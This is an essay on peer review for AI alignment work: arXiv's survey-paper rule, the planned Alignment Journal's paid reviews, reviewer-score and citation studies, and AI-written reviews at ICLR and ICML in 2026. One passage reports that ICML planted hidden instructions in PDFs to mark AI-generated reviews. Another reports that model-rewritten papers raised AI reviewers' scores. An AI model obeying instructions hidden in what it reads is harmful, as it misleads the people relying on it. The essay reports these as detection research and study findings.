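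On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced the change that matters most to safety authors. Its computer-science section would consider review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view, only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated bibliographies. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules. Moderators had previously made exceptions for articles of academic interest by researchers they knew of.

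The Decoder noted that the rule does not cover ordinary research papers, including those on technology's effects on society. A team that tests a safety technique can still post its results as before. But someone who surveys alignment methods, or argues that a common way of training AI is dangerous, now has to pass peer review first. Acceptance at a workshop may not be enough, since the rule lists only journals and conferences.

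Stanford Libraries offers a repository that gives preprints by Stanford authors a permanent identifier. Independent researchers can still use a forum or a personal website, but academics outside the safety community are less likely to find their work there. The rule thus burdens conceptual papers most, which conference reviewers may be least inclined to accept.

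## The case for a dedicated alignment journal

Some researchers want formal peer review for alignment but doubt that any existing venue can provide it. They think conference reviewers rarely know the subject well enough, and that forum comments are too patchy to replace review. A group that started with two small conference proceedings is now launching a specialist journal, the Alignment Journal, and plans to pay its reviewers.

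### The 2021 proposal

In *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* (2021), a contributor to the Alignment Forum described two problems. First, authors struggled to get expert review. Reviewers at NeurIPS might give useful comments, but probably not the ones an alignment researcher would give, and papers that appeared only on arXiv or the forum seldom got deep feedback. Second, reviewed work was scattered across many venues. People found new papers by following researchers they already knew, which made it harder for unfamiliar ideas to reach them.

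The contributor added in the comments that the only knowledgeable review of such work took place in private Google documents. Readers never saw it, and authors without connections could not get it.

The proposed journal's editors would have included one from each large research group and perhaps some independent researchers. Authors would have explained how their work helped to align AI and, in a separate document, whether publishing it could be dangerous. Reviewers would have signed their reviews, since people in a small field can usually guess who wrote them. The contributor thought the journal would not create pressure to publish as long as jobs and grants did not depend on it. But if publication in the journal were a reliable sign of good work, employers and funders would have good reason to consider it when deciding whom to hire or fund.

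Most of the criticism was about prestige. One commenter argued that a journal can certify quality only if people already respect it, and that a new one would start near the bottom. Another had heard safety researchers say of work in an existing journal on artificial general intelligence that "it's probably not worth reading". The first commenter thought a journal might make sense within about three years, once most of these conditions held:

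- Safety researchers were publishing 3 to 10 times as many papers a year as researchers in causal inference, a neighbouring field with its own journal.
- About six well-established professors who cared about alignment wanted to be editors.
- More than 20 great papers a year could not get into other leading AI journals, compared with about 2 at the time.
- There was more than a 20% chance that someone else would start a worse journal within three years.

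The field has grown since then. But nobody seems to have counted the great papers that cannot find a venue. The top-tier conferences also now accept so many more safety papers that fewer authors may need a new journal. AAAI, another large AI conference, created a special track on alignment for its 2026 meeting, according to the call for papers reproduced in Language Log's *Alignment*.

Other commenters feared that a separate journal would cut safety researchers off from mainstream AI and do little for their careers. The contributor replied that hiring in computer science depends on conferences, so the journal could accept extended versions of conference papers. A commenter on *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment* who had published in physics doubted that peer review gave much feedback, saying that the only useful comment they had ever received from a reviewer pointed out a typo in an equation.

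### Two trial runs

About 120 people attended ILIAD, an alignment conference in Berkeley, in 2024. Its organisers then spent more than eight months putting together a peer-reviewed collection of nine workshop papers. In *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025) they called this "silly" and said it should take two months at most. They had asked each author who submitted a paper to review two others, assigned at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. Authors had made a similar complaint about the big conferences. The organisers had worried most about getting enough submissions, but they did get enough, and they thought the overall quality was good.

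They tried paying reviewers for the next issue, which accompanied the August 2025 ODYSSEY conference. A useful review earned $200 and an excellent one $400, and the reviewer who summarised the discussion for readers got another $100. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so with the summary, each paper cost about $850.

The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond to authors after the conference. The organisers could not tell whether the money or the conference deadline explained the fast start. When they described the trial in 2026, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked what they thought of the payments. The trial therefore gives a good idea of what paid review costs, but very little evidence about whether it produces better reviews.

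### How the Alignment Journal would review a paper

In April 2026 Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues, in *An Alignment Journal*, set out how the new journal might work. Jess Riedel, a researcher at NTT Research, and Dan MacKinlay, formerly of Australia's national information technology laboratory, are its managing editors. They chose a journal over a conference so that they could publish all year round and recruit reviewers from neighbouring disciplines, instead of relying on whoever had submitted a paper. Under their tentative plans, review would go as follows:

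1. The authors post a preprint under their own names and submit the paper.
2. An editor rejects clearly unsuitable papers. AI tools help by pointing out possible errors that the editor can check.
3. The journal announces the remaining papers publicly, and any researcher can nominate themselves or someone else as a reviewer. The editor chooses among the candidates by expertise, and typically invites no more than one person whom the authors suggested.
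4. The reviewers discuss the paper privately with the authors. They know who the authors are, but the authors do not know who they are.
5. If the journal accepts the paper, one reviewer writes a public "reviewer abstract", which appears beside the authors' own. The journal also names the reviewers, unless an editor makes an exception.
6. If the journal rejects the paper, the reviewers stay anonymous. The authors may publish the discussion if, for example, they think the review was unfair.

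Open nomination is meant to avoid the mismatches at ILIAD. An editor cannot know everyone who understands an unusual paper, and someone who volunteers to read it is probably interested in it. A volunteer may be the author's friend or rival, but the founders think this is no worse than letting authors suggest reviewers, which many journals do. A disadvantage for authors is that anyone can see which papers entered review but were not published.

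The reviewer abstract is meant to preserve what reviewers learn about a paper. They may spend days on it, but at most journals readers learn only that it was accepted. A reviewer abstract describes the paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, and who is likely to find it worth reading. For ODYSSEY, Daniel Herrmann wrote one about a paper by Abram Demski on updateless decision theory. He explained what the theorems showed, said that they relied on strong assumptions, and warned that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic".

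Authors can ask for changes to the reviewer abstract and withdraw the paper if they don't get them. A reviewer who wants the paper published may soften a criticism to avoid a withdrawal. The organisers saw very little conflict over the abstracts at ODYSSEY, and Herrmann's abstract suggests that reviewers can still be fairly blunt.

Naming reviewers only after acceptance might make rejection the safer choice for a cautious reviewer. A reviewer who recommends a paper that turns out to be wrong will have their name attached to it, while one who gets a good paper rejected remains anonymous. The founders acknowledge that reviewers could still unfairly block good papers anonymously.

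### What reviewers would earn

The founders expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review, and about $3,000 in total for each paper. They gave one possible formula as a starting point. If a paper has *p* pages, not counting appendices, a reviewer would earn

$$q(100+20p)+100w+300a$$

dollars. Here *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for a standard one, *w* is the number of weeks by which the review beats a four-week deadline, and *a* is 1 if the reviewer also writes the reviewer abstract and 0 otherwise. For a 20-page paper, the Alignment Journal's two examples work out like this:

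| Part of the payment | Standard review within three weeks | Excellent review within two weeks, plus the abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay | $500 | $500 |
| Extra for excellence | $0 | $500 |
| Speed bonus | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | $0 | $300 |
| Total | $600 | $1,500 |

Reviewers of papers under ten pages could earn more by hurrying than by being thorough. For an eight-page paper, an excellent review earns an extra $260, but submitting it within a week earns an extra $300. Longer papers also cost more to review, which gives editors a reason to prefer short ones. The founders think this may be a good thing, because editors who don't pay for reviews can be careless with reviewers' time.

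They defend the cost by comparing it with the $50,000 to $200,000 that they say a typical American research paper costs to produce. The cost looks harder to justify when compared with that of AI review. AAAI gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review for its 2026 conference an AI-written review, for less than $1 a paper. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine measures of quality, and one of the biggest gaps was in spotting technical errors.

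However, the AI reviews were weak at judging novelty and significance, and only 13.8% of reviewers said that an AI review had changed their evaluation. The significance of a conceptual paper's argument is often the hardest thing to judge, so the journal has most reason to pay people for that judgement. The Alignment Journal plans to let reviewers use AI as they like. It may also give them a specialised AI report costing about $30, but only after they have submitted their own reviews, so that they do not simply follow it.

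### Risks and criticisms

The founders published their own list of what could go wrong with paying reviewers:

- People who review out of goodwill may stop doing so once money is involved, as in the well-known example of blood donation.
- Reviewers may dispute an editor's judgement of their work, or suspect that favourable reviews earn more.
- Other academics may see the payments as one more way for researchers to pocket charitable money.
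- Editors may be more generous to people they know.
- Some reviewers cannot accept payment, including most staff of government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and foreign students on certain visas. The journal would let them direct the money to a charity, which the founders admit is a much weaker incentive.

They also conceded, when announcing the project, that it could become a bottleneck where researchers chase status. Their plan for awards could make this worse. They would like to accept papers fairly freely and mark the best with distinctions such as paper of the year. Editors would choose the winners, so most of the prestige would come from a process that is less transparent than review and harder to appeal.

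Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid in such a small field. Riedel said money from AI companies would bring more risk and appearance of bias than it was worth, though he would consider personal donations from the companies' current or former employees. Charitable funds are paying for the first year, but one adviser, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, is on OpenAI's safety team, and one senior editor, Benjamin Van Roy, leads a team at Google DeepMind. An adviser may act as ombudsman and hear complaints against editors.

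One reader complained that the announcement seemed to address LessWrong users and not the wider research community. Riedel replied that the team had not been aiming at LessWrong, said the wording was "just how we tend to talk", and promised to make it more conventional. The complaint matters because the journal needs outside academics to submit and review papers.

The journal's scope is also narrow. According to the Alignment Journal, a paper should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". A theorem would qualify, and so would a conceptual argument "precise enough to be wrong". The editors will reject without review any benchmark papers, tests of AI capabilities that make no theoretical advance, and interpretability papers that only report findings from inside a model. They are also unlikely to review work on AI governance.

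These rules make sense if the aim is to get expert review for work that conferences neglect, such as agent foundations, which the journal especially welcomes. They do much less for the other problem in the 2021 proposal, because anyone following alignment research will still have to check conferences, company websites and forums, and now the journal too.

The journal has started inviting selected authors to submit papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It has eight senior editors and seven advisers. It does not appear to have published any papers yet, so no one can use citations to test whether it makes work more influential. Riedel has said that the team hopes to eventually publish papers within about a month of submission.

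### Evaluation without acceptance

The Unjournal, which works mainly on economics and other social science, separates expert review from publication. It pays experts to assess papers that are already public and posts their reports and ratings online. It does not accept or reject papers, so authors can still send them to a journal.

*Global priorities* argues that a journal's prestige is a poor signal of quality. Readers judge a paper by where it was published without knowing why it was accepted there. The reason may have been good research, the author's connections, or a clever choice of where to submit.

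The Unjournal has evaluated a survey of experts on best practices for developing advanced AI safely, and a forecasting tournament on existential risks. But its *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that after more than a year of treating AI as a priority, the team had no clear strategy for the subject. It had also struggled to work quickly. In October 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord posted an influential estimate of how inefficiently one kind of AI training scales, based partly on company charts with missing numbers. Six months later, nobody had independently checked his chain of calculations, and The Unjournal was asking whether doing so was still worthwhile.

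AI might help a dedicated journal review papers faster. According to the Alignment Journal, the Unjournal's preliminary comparison of about 33 to 45 evaluations found that the best AI models' overall ratings agreed with human ratings about as well as human ratings agreed with each other. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and the result would be less impressive if the human evaluators often disagreed.

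David Reinstein of The Unjournal helped write the Alignment Journal's plans, and The Unjournal has asked how it could cover more technical safety research without duplicating the journal's work. The two projects differ most in how they treat weak papers. The Alignment Journal will publish reviewer abstracts only for papers it accepts, so readers will rarely see its harshest reviews. The Unjournal can publish harshly critical evaluations. But an author who receives a very positive one still has no acceptance to list on a CV, and many hiring committees will look for that first.

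## Whether reviewers' scores predict later citations

The Alignment Journal has no citation record yet, but the top machine-learning conferences have long ones, and many of their reviews are public. Researchers can therefore check whether the papers that reviewers rated highest were later cited most. This should happen only if reviewers broadly agree about which papers are good and the qualities they agree on attract citations.

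The available studies cover machine learning in general. Until recently, top-tier conferences accepted so few safety papers that those papers can hardly have affected most of the results. Scores may predict citations less well for safety papers, because reviewers are more likely to be unfamiliar with the subject, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, set up two independent committees and sent 166 papers to both. The committees made the same decision on 123 papers, accepting 22 and rejecting 101, and disagreed on the other 43, or 26%.

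Each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. If they had picked that many at random, they would have disagreed on about 64 papers and both accepted about 11. The real committees agreed a good deal more often than that, but each accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. If NeurIPS had repeated its review with new reviewers, about half of the accepted papers would probably have been different.

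To find out where the disagreement came from, Cortes and Lawrence modelled each score as a sum of three parts:

$$y_{ij}=f_i+b_j+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $y_{ij}$ is the score that reviewer *j* gives paper *i*, $f_i$ is the quality that all reviewers see in the paper, $b_j$ is how generous or harsh the reviewer is in general, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Reviewers usually score several papers, so the model can estimate each reviewer's generosity and subtract it. Personal opinion made up about half of the variance in the calibrated scores.

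Averaging several reviews reduces the effect of each reviewer's personal opinion. If personal opinion and the reviewers' shared view of a paper's quality contribute equally to the variance in a single score, the shared view accounts for *k*/(*k*+1) of the variance in an average of *k* scores, or three quarters with three reviewers. Decisions on borderline papers still depend heavily on who reviews them.

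In the model, "quality" means whatever reviewers agree on, including any shared preference for strong benchmark results or fashionable subjects. Cortes and Lawrence warned against trying to remove personal opinion from reviewing. A committee whose members all had the same taste would be more consistent but might reject the same unusual papers every year.

NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with more papers. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, gives figures for both years:

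| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers sent to both committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Both rejected | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other also accepted | 50.6% | 49.4% |

The results of the 2021 experiment hardly differed from those of seven years earlier. The researchers who ran it warned that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. Reviewers find it easier to agree on which papers are weak than on which are the very best, so a shorter list of accepted papers would depend more on luck. They also advised authors not to be too discouraged by a rejection.

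In 2021 the two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586, which limits how well either committee's scores can predict citations. Even if citations depended entirely on the quality that both committees could see, their correlation with one committee's scores would be at most √0.586, or about 0.77. Researchers find far lower correlations, so inconsistent reviewing is probably not the main reason that scores predict citations poorly. Citations must depend largely on things that reviewers do not see or do not reward.

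Conferences rarely have a second committee review the same submissions, because hundreds of papers would need another set of reviewers. Huang, an independent researcher, instead used 134,912 public ICLR reviews to simulate second committees for 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees reversed 20–25% of decisions, with no clear upward trend, although submissions grew about 24-fold.

These figures are probably a little low. When Huang compared the method with the 2021 experiment, assuming four reviewers per paper, it estimated 21.9% disagreement, while the real committees disagreed on 26.6% of the papers that received a decision. One likely reason is that ICLR reviewers can change their scores after reading each other's reviews. The public data contain only the final scores, so the model counts some of this convergence as agreement about quality.

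### Citations seven years later

In 2021 Cortes and Lawrence looked up citation counts for the papers submitted in 2014. They had counts for 414 accepted papers and traced 680 of the rejected ones.

| Reviewers' rating | Papers | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 414 accepted | 0.05 |
| Predicted impact | 414 accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | 414 accepted | 0.25 |
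| Quality | 680 rejected | 0.22 |

Among accepted papers, quality scores barely predicted citations. Reviewers' direct predictions of impact did somewhat better, but still explained less than 3% of the variation. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, perhaps because they felt surer about clearly written papers on popular subjects, which also tend to attract more citations. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

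Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. They recommended putting less weight on top-tier publications when judging individual researchers.

Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, viewed the 2014 experiment more favourably. They wrote that the experiment's scores correlate "moderately well" with each other and with the logarithm of citations. The results depend heavily on which papers one includes.

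### Range restriction

A conference accepts mostly papers with high scores, so scores vary much less among its accepted papers than among all its submissions. This weakens any correlation between scores and citations among the accepted papers, even if reviewers judge them just as well as the rest. Statisticians call this range restriction.

Let *r* be the correlation across all submissions, and let *u* be the spread of scores (the standard deviation) among accepted papers, divided by the spread among all submissions. If the relation is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation among accepted papers is

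$$r'=\frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

Suppose the correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations is 0.30 across all submissions, and accepted papers have 40% of the full spread of scores. The correlation among accepted papers is then only about 0.12. An analyst who looked only at those papers would conclude that reviewers' scores predict almost nothing about later citations.

Scores vary more among rejected papers than among accepted ones because more papers are rejected. If scores followed a bell curve and the conference accepted exactly the top quarter, the spread of scores would be 49% of the full spread among accepted papers and 73% among rejected ones. The hypothetical correlation of 0.30 would fall to 0.15 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones. The actual correlations for 2014 were 0.05 among accepted papers and 0.22 among rejected ones.

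Much of the contrast that Cortes and Lawrence found could therefore arise even if reviewers judged good papers as accurately as poor ones. The correlation for accepted papers is still lower than this simple model predicts, but chance could explain most of the gap. With 414 papers, the correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.15.

Area chairs may have lowered the correlation further, since they do not simply follow the scores. A paper accepted despite a low score usually has something else in its favour, such as one very enthusiastic reviewer, which may also help it attract citations.

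In these data, reviewers' scores hardly separated the more influential accepted papers from the less influential ones. That is not enough to conclude that reviewers were bad at identifying good papers, because they may still have picked the better papers out of all the submissions. Readers rely on that selection when they use the conference's name as a filter.

Analysing accepted and rejected papers together is an easy way to avoid range restriction, but acceptance may itself bring a paper readers, which would make reviewers look better at predicting citations than they are. To separate the effect of acceptance cleanly from reviewers' ability to predict citations, a conference would have to accept some papers at random, whatever their scores, and few authors would support that.

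### Newer studies of scores and citations

*An Open Review of OpenReview* (2020) compared reviewers' average scores for ICLR 2020 submissions with the number of citations each paper received per day since it first appeared online. The rank correlation was 0.46 across all submissions, but it was small among accepted papers alone and among rejected papers alone.

The study attributes most of the 0.46 correlation to exposure, because papers with high scores get into the conference, where more people see them. But even if the conference brought them no extra readers, range restriction would lower the correlation to about 0.25 among accepted papers, under the same bell-curve assumptions as before. The study appeared in the same year as the conference, so it could count only early citations.

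*What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* (2021) examined ICLR papers from 2017 to 2019 and found no sign that rejection affected their citations. This is some evidence against the exposure explanation, but the finding seems to rest on a plot of papers ordered by score, which is not a careful test.

*Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) reports the largest recent set of correlations, for accepted papers only. It compared average scores with the logarithm of citations per month and found a correlation of 0.148 for 4,920 ICLR papers, and between 0.085 and 0.103 for NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2023. These correlations are very low, though slightly higher than the 0.05 from NeurIPS 2014. Range restriction affects them too, and the study narrowed the range further by leaving out papers with no citations.

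Many readers mainly want scores to help them avoid missing the few papers that will matter most, and reviewers have a mixed record at this. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) examined 126 ICLR papers using citations from their first 12 months. The ten papers with the highest human scores included 5 of the 13 most cited. A random choice of ten would include about one on average, and at least 5 about once in a thousand tries. Several AI review methods did worse than the human reviewers, finding between 1 and 4 of the 13.

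That is a good result for reviewers, but the sample is small and leaves out most submissions that were neither accepted nor posted as preprints, as well as papers with no citations or no identifier to search by. Early citation data can also be poor. An earlier collection recorded no first-year citations for 57% of 123 papers, compared with 8% in the newer one.

Reviewers at ICML 2023 also did better than chance, but the conference rejected some papers that were later highly cited. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) reports that 22 of the submissions it studied later received more than 150 citations, of which the conference had accepted 15 and rejected 7. Authors who submitted several papers had also ranked their own work, and these rankings predicted citations better than reviewers' scores did. Even among papers with similar scores, those their authors had ranked higher received more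 citations.

Authors know their work far better than a reviewer who has spent a few hours on it. They can also promote their favourite papers, which would make their rankings look more accurate. If a conference used the rankings to make decisions, authors would have a reason to rank strategically.

*ReviewGuard* (2026) followed 2,365 papers that were published after an initial rejection, and about 12% of them eventually received at least 120 citations. The study's AI model distinguished these papers from the rest more clearly than human ratings did. But the sample includes only papers that reviewers had turned down, so it makes reviewers look less accurate than they would across all submissions. It also leaves out the many rejected papers that were never published.

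An average score also hides how much reviewers disagreed, which may help predict citations. *What Have We Learned from OpenReview?* found that highly cited ICLR papers tended to have more divided scores. Perhaps an original paper is more likely to please one reviewer and annoy another. If so, a conference that ranks papers by average score will undervalue some of its most interesting submissions.

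Reviewers' scores are even worse at predicting disruptiveness, which is roughly how far later work builds on a paper instead of on its predecessors. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found almost no relation between an accepted ICLR paper's average score and its disruptiveness. This result is subject to range restriction, but the study also compared 8,586 accepted papers with 13,716 rejected ones and found no significant difference in average disruptiveness. Rejected papers were slightly more common among the most disruptive tenth. Reviewers may be better at recognising solid work that many people will use than at recognising a change of direction.

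### Talks, posters and rejections

Conferences also rank their accepted papers publicly. Most authors present a poster, while fewer receive a "spotlight" or give a talk, called an oral. If reviewers and chairs can identify the best papers, orals should receive more citations than posters.

*ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025), a web page dated December 2025, compares citations from Google Scholar. Its medians are as follows:

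| Type of paper | ICLR | NeurIPS | ICML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral | 23.5 | 54 | 48 |
| Spotlight | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Poster | 12 | 14 | 6 |
| Rejected | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At all three conferences, the median oral has about twice as many citations as the median poster, or more, and the median rejected paper has almost none. Spotlights do no better than posters at NeurIPS. At ICLR, spotlights average 84 citations and posters average 122, probably because a few posters have very high counts. The most-cited rejected ICLR paper has 19,629 citations.

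Unfortunately, the comparison has serious faults:

- It pools all years without adjusting for age. The NeurIPS papers date from 1987 to 2025, so a type of presentation that was more common in earlier years will look more influential.
- The labels do not mean the same thing every year. ICML's three most-cited papers from 2018 are all orals, as are the three from 2019, while those from 2022 are all spotlights. The conference probably gave most of its papers those labels in those years.
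- It appears to treat missing counts as −1. Rejected ICML papers have an average of −0.3 citations, which is impossible, and even the most-cited NeurIPS papers from 2025 have −1.
- It includes only 1,213 rejected papers from NeurIPS and 185 from ICML, although more than 16,000 submissions to NeurIPS failed to get in during 2025 alone. NeurIPS authors choose whether to release the reviews of a rejected paper, so those 1,213 are unlikely to be typical.

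The ICLR figures are the most useful because they include 17,379 rejected papers. The gap between a median of 12 citations for posters and 1 for rejected papers is too large to dismiss, but part of it may be due to age, since many rejected papers come from recent years, when submissions were highest. A better comparison would use papers from one conference in one year, once they were several years old. It would still have to allow for the extra attention that a talk brings.

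### AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026

All these studies assume that a score is a person's judgement, which is no longer a safe assumption. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, November 2025) reported that 15,899 of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were fully AI-generated, and that more than half of all the reviews showed some use of AI. Pangram sells the detector that produced these figures, so it benefits if people think the problem is serious.

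The company tested its detector on ICLR reviews from 2022, and the detector did not mistake any human review for a fully AI-generated one. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) checked the 2026 labels against authors' complaints about AI-written reviews, and 50 of 58 matched. But authors probably complain mostly about blatant cases, which are the easiest to detect.

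Reviews that are partly human are much harder to classify. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pangram labelled 3.1% of human reviews that an AI model had only polished as AI-generated. That error alone cannot explain Pangram's result, because it would produce only about 2,350 false labels even if people had written every ICLR review and then polished it with AI. But some reviewers may have made their own notes and asked a model to turn them into a full review. Saha and colleagues think the 21% probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement.

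Another detector, *Sem-Detect* (2026), classified 5% of the reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers as fully AI-generated and 61% as human reviews refined with AI. Pangram's figures were 24% and 32%. Both detectors found AI involvement in more than half of the reviews, but their estimates of the fully AI-generated share differ, and the true share is unknown.

In its retrospective on the 2026 review process, ICLR says it ran two detectors on all the reviews and told area chairs which ones both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. It does not say how many there were. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result.

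ICML had firmer evidence that year, because it hid instructions in the papers' PDFs that would leave a detectable mark in an AI-written review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the conference rejected 497 papers linked to 398 reviewers who had broken its rules on AI. Baumann and colleagues put the share of reviews caught at about 1%. AI use was at least that common, since the hidden instructions worked only when reviewers gave the PDF to a model, and some reviewers were allowed to use AI to understand papers and polish their reviews.

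AI-written reviews seem to make scores less informative. Emi found that ICLR reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores. Baumann and colleagues studied 8,015 ICLR papers with at least one human and one AI-generated review. In a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper has the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score about 71%. This gap may be partly because papers usually had more human reviews to average.

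Authors can also raise the scores AI reviewers give their papers without improving the research. Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers in response to an AI review, with no human involvement, and the AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. If conferences relied more on AI reviews, scores would depend more on how well a paper's style suited the model.

It is too early to test whether the ICLR 2026 scores predict citations, and both AI and a data leak will complicate the test. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of authors and reviewers. After reports of threats and attempts at collusion, ICLR reset every score to its value before authors replied and assigned new area chairs to make the decisions. Later comparisons with earlier years' scores will need to allow for the reset, because most earlier ICLR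 scores had already changed in response to authors and other reviewers.

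## Whether a venue adds citations of its own

A venue's name may help a reader predict which papers will matter. Publication there may also cause a paper to receive citations that it would not have received elsewhere. This second effect matters to an author deciding whether to spend months on a submission, but not to someone who is only choosing what to read.

### Forecasting from the venue or from early citations

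Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* that a paper's venue predicts its later citations poorly. They compared venue with early citations as predictors for 3,710 computational-linguistics papers from 2016. The number of citations a paper received in 2017 had a correlation of 0.81 with the number it received in 2020 and 0.64 with the number in 2023.

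The second was the venue. They gave each paper a 1 if it had appeared in a particular venue and a 0 if it had not, and correlated that with its citations in each year:

| Venue | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACL main conference | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| EMNLP, another leading conference | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| TACL, a selective journal | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
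| Workshops | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

They found a similar pattern in about a million biomedical papers. Papers with 20 or more citations in the year after publication averaged 56 in the fourth year, compared with 30 for papers in *Science* and 28 for papers in *Nature*.

This last comparison is biased in favor of early citations, because the group with 20 or more is the top 2% of all the papers, chosen by the same measure that the study then uses to judge them. The medians for the two journals also look oddly low, at 8 for *Science* and 5 for *Nature*, compared with 12 for the less prestigious *Nature Communications*. This is probably because the data include news items and short commentaries, which few people cite.

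A bigger problem is that a paper has few or no citations when a conference accepts it. Church and colleagues propose that authors post everything on arXiv and that conferences review only papers with impressive early citations, plus some that established researchers nominate. Each nominator would review four papers in return. But people have to read a paper before they can cite it, and without a venue's selection the first readers would probably rely more on the author's name. Unlike early citations, authors' rankings of their own work are available at submission, and they predicted citations at ICML 2023.

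### Why the venue's correlations are so low

The correlations for venues are low partly because a yes-or-no variable cannot follow a quantity that ranges from zero to thousands. If a venue publishes a share *p* of all the papers, the correlation between appearing there and citations is

$$r=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sigma}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where *μ*₁ is the average number of citations for papers in the venue, *μ*₀ is the average for all the others, and *σ* is the standard deviation across all papers.

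EMNLP published 269 of the 3,710 papers, or about 7%. They averaged 25.8 citations in 2020, while the rest averaged about 8.7. The standard deviation was 59, so the correlation is only about 0.08, but most readers would still consider a threefold difference worth knowing about.

Early citations predict later citations less well when they are reduced to a yes or no in the same way. In the same collection, 190 papers had at least 20 citations in 2017, and they averaged 115 in 2020. The formula gives a correlation of about 0.41 between belonging to that group and citations in 2020, half the 0.81 for the full count. Early citations still predict much better than any single venue, but more than half of their apparent lead over EMNLP comes from using the full count instead of a yes or no.

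The study also has a fairer test, a regression that predicts a paper's percentile rank four years after publication from its venue and early citations together. Among papers from 2016 with equal early citations, the predicted rank of a TACL paper is about 13 percentile points higher than that of a workshop paper. Compared with having no early citations, having two raises the predicted rank by about the same amount, and having ten or more raises it by 55 points.

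Even this regression may understate the venue's effect. Suppose a conference talk leads ten people to cite a paper the following year. The regression counts those ten as early citations, so its estimate of the venue's effect includes only what the venue adds beyond them. That is the right estimate for a reader who already knows the early citation count, but it excludes citations that the venue caused.

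Venue is also hard to use for judging a single paper because citation counts vary so much within each venue. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) finds that ICLR papers from 2014 to 2024 have a mean of 230 citations but a median of 35, both the highest among the conferences it covers. *Do top conferences contain well cited papers or junk?* (2019) concludes that this kind of spread makes it meaningless to evaluate a paper by its venue alone. It also questions whether a low acceptance rate means much. Talks at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2008, when 4% of submissions earned one, had roughly the same distribution of citations as posters in 2014, when the rate was 30%. The field changed a lot in those six years, though, so this is not strong evidence about selectivity.

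### The same paper before and after publication

*Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found a strong correlation between the acceptance rates of computer-systems conferences and the median citations of their papers. But it notes that authors who expect few citations may send their papers to less competitive conferences, which would produce the same correlation.

If conferences will not accept papers at random, the next best test of a venue's effect is to compare citations to the same paper published in two venues. Several journals occasionally print the same article, such as a consensus statement by a medical group. *Inferring the causal effect of journals on citations* (Traag, 2019) cites three studies of such articles, in which the copy in the higher-impact journal received more citations. Since the text is identical, the quality of the work cannot explain the difference.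 However, these articles are unusual, and the result may not hold for others.

Traag used preprints to apply the same idea to ordinary papers. While a paper is only on arXiv, no journal's name can influence how often people cite it. He linked about 727,000 arXiv preprints, mostly in physics and mathematics, to their published versions and compared citations before and after publication.

A simple before-and-after comparison would mislead, because papers attract fewer new citations as they age and because papers with many citations tend to attract more. His model allows for both. It gives each paper an underlying citation rate *φ*, which may reflect its quality, its subject or its authors' fame, and gives each journal a multiplier *θ* that applies from the day of publication. The expected number of citations in the long run is then about

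$$30\,(e^{\varphi\theta}-1)$$

A journal's impact correlated with both its papers' underlying citation rates (0.54 on average) and its multiplier, *θ* (0.45 on average). If journals only picked papers that were going to be cited often anyway, *θ* would be unrelated to prestige. Prestigious journals therefore seem both to select papers that attract citations and to add more.

For papers on condensed matter in 2016, *Nature* had an estimated multiplier between 6.0 and 9.9. Because citations lead to more citations, final counts differ by more than the multiplier. Under the model, a paper with 200 citations in *Nature* would have had fewer than 10 if it had stayed on arXiv and almost 350 if it had appeared in *Science*.

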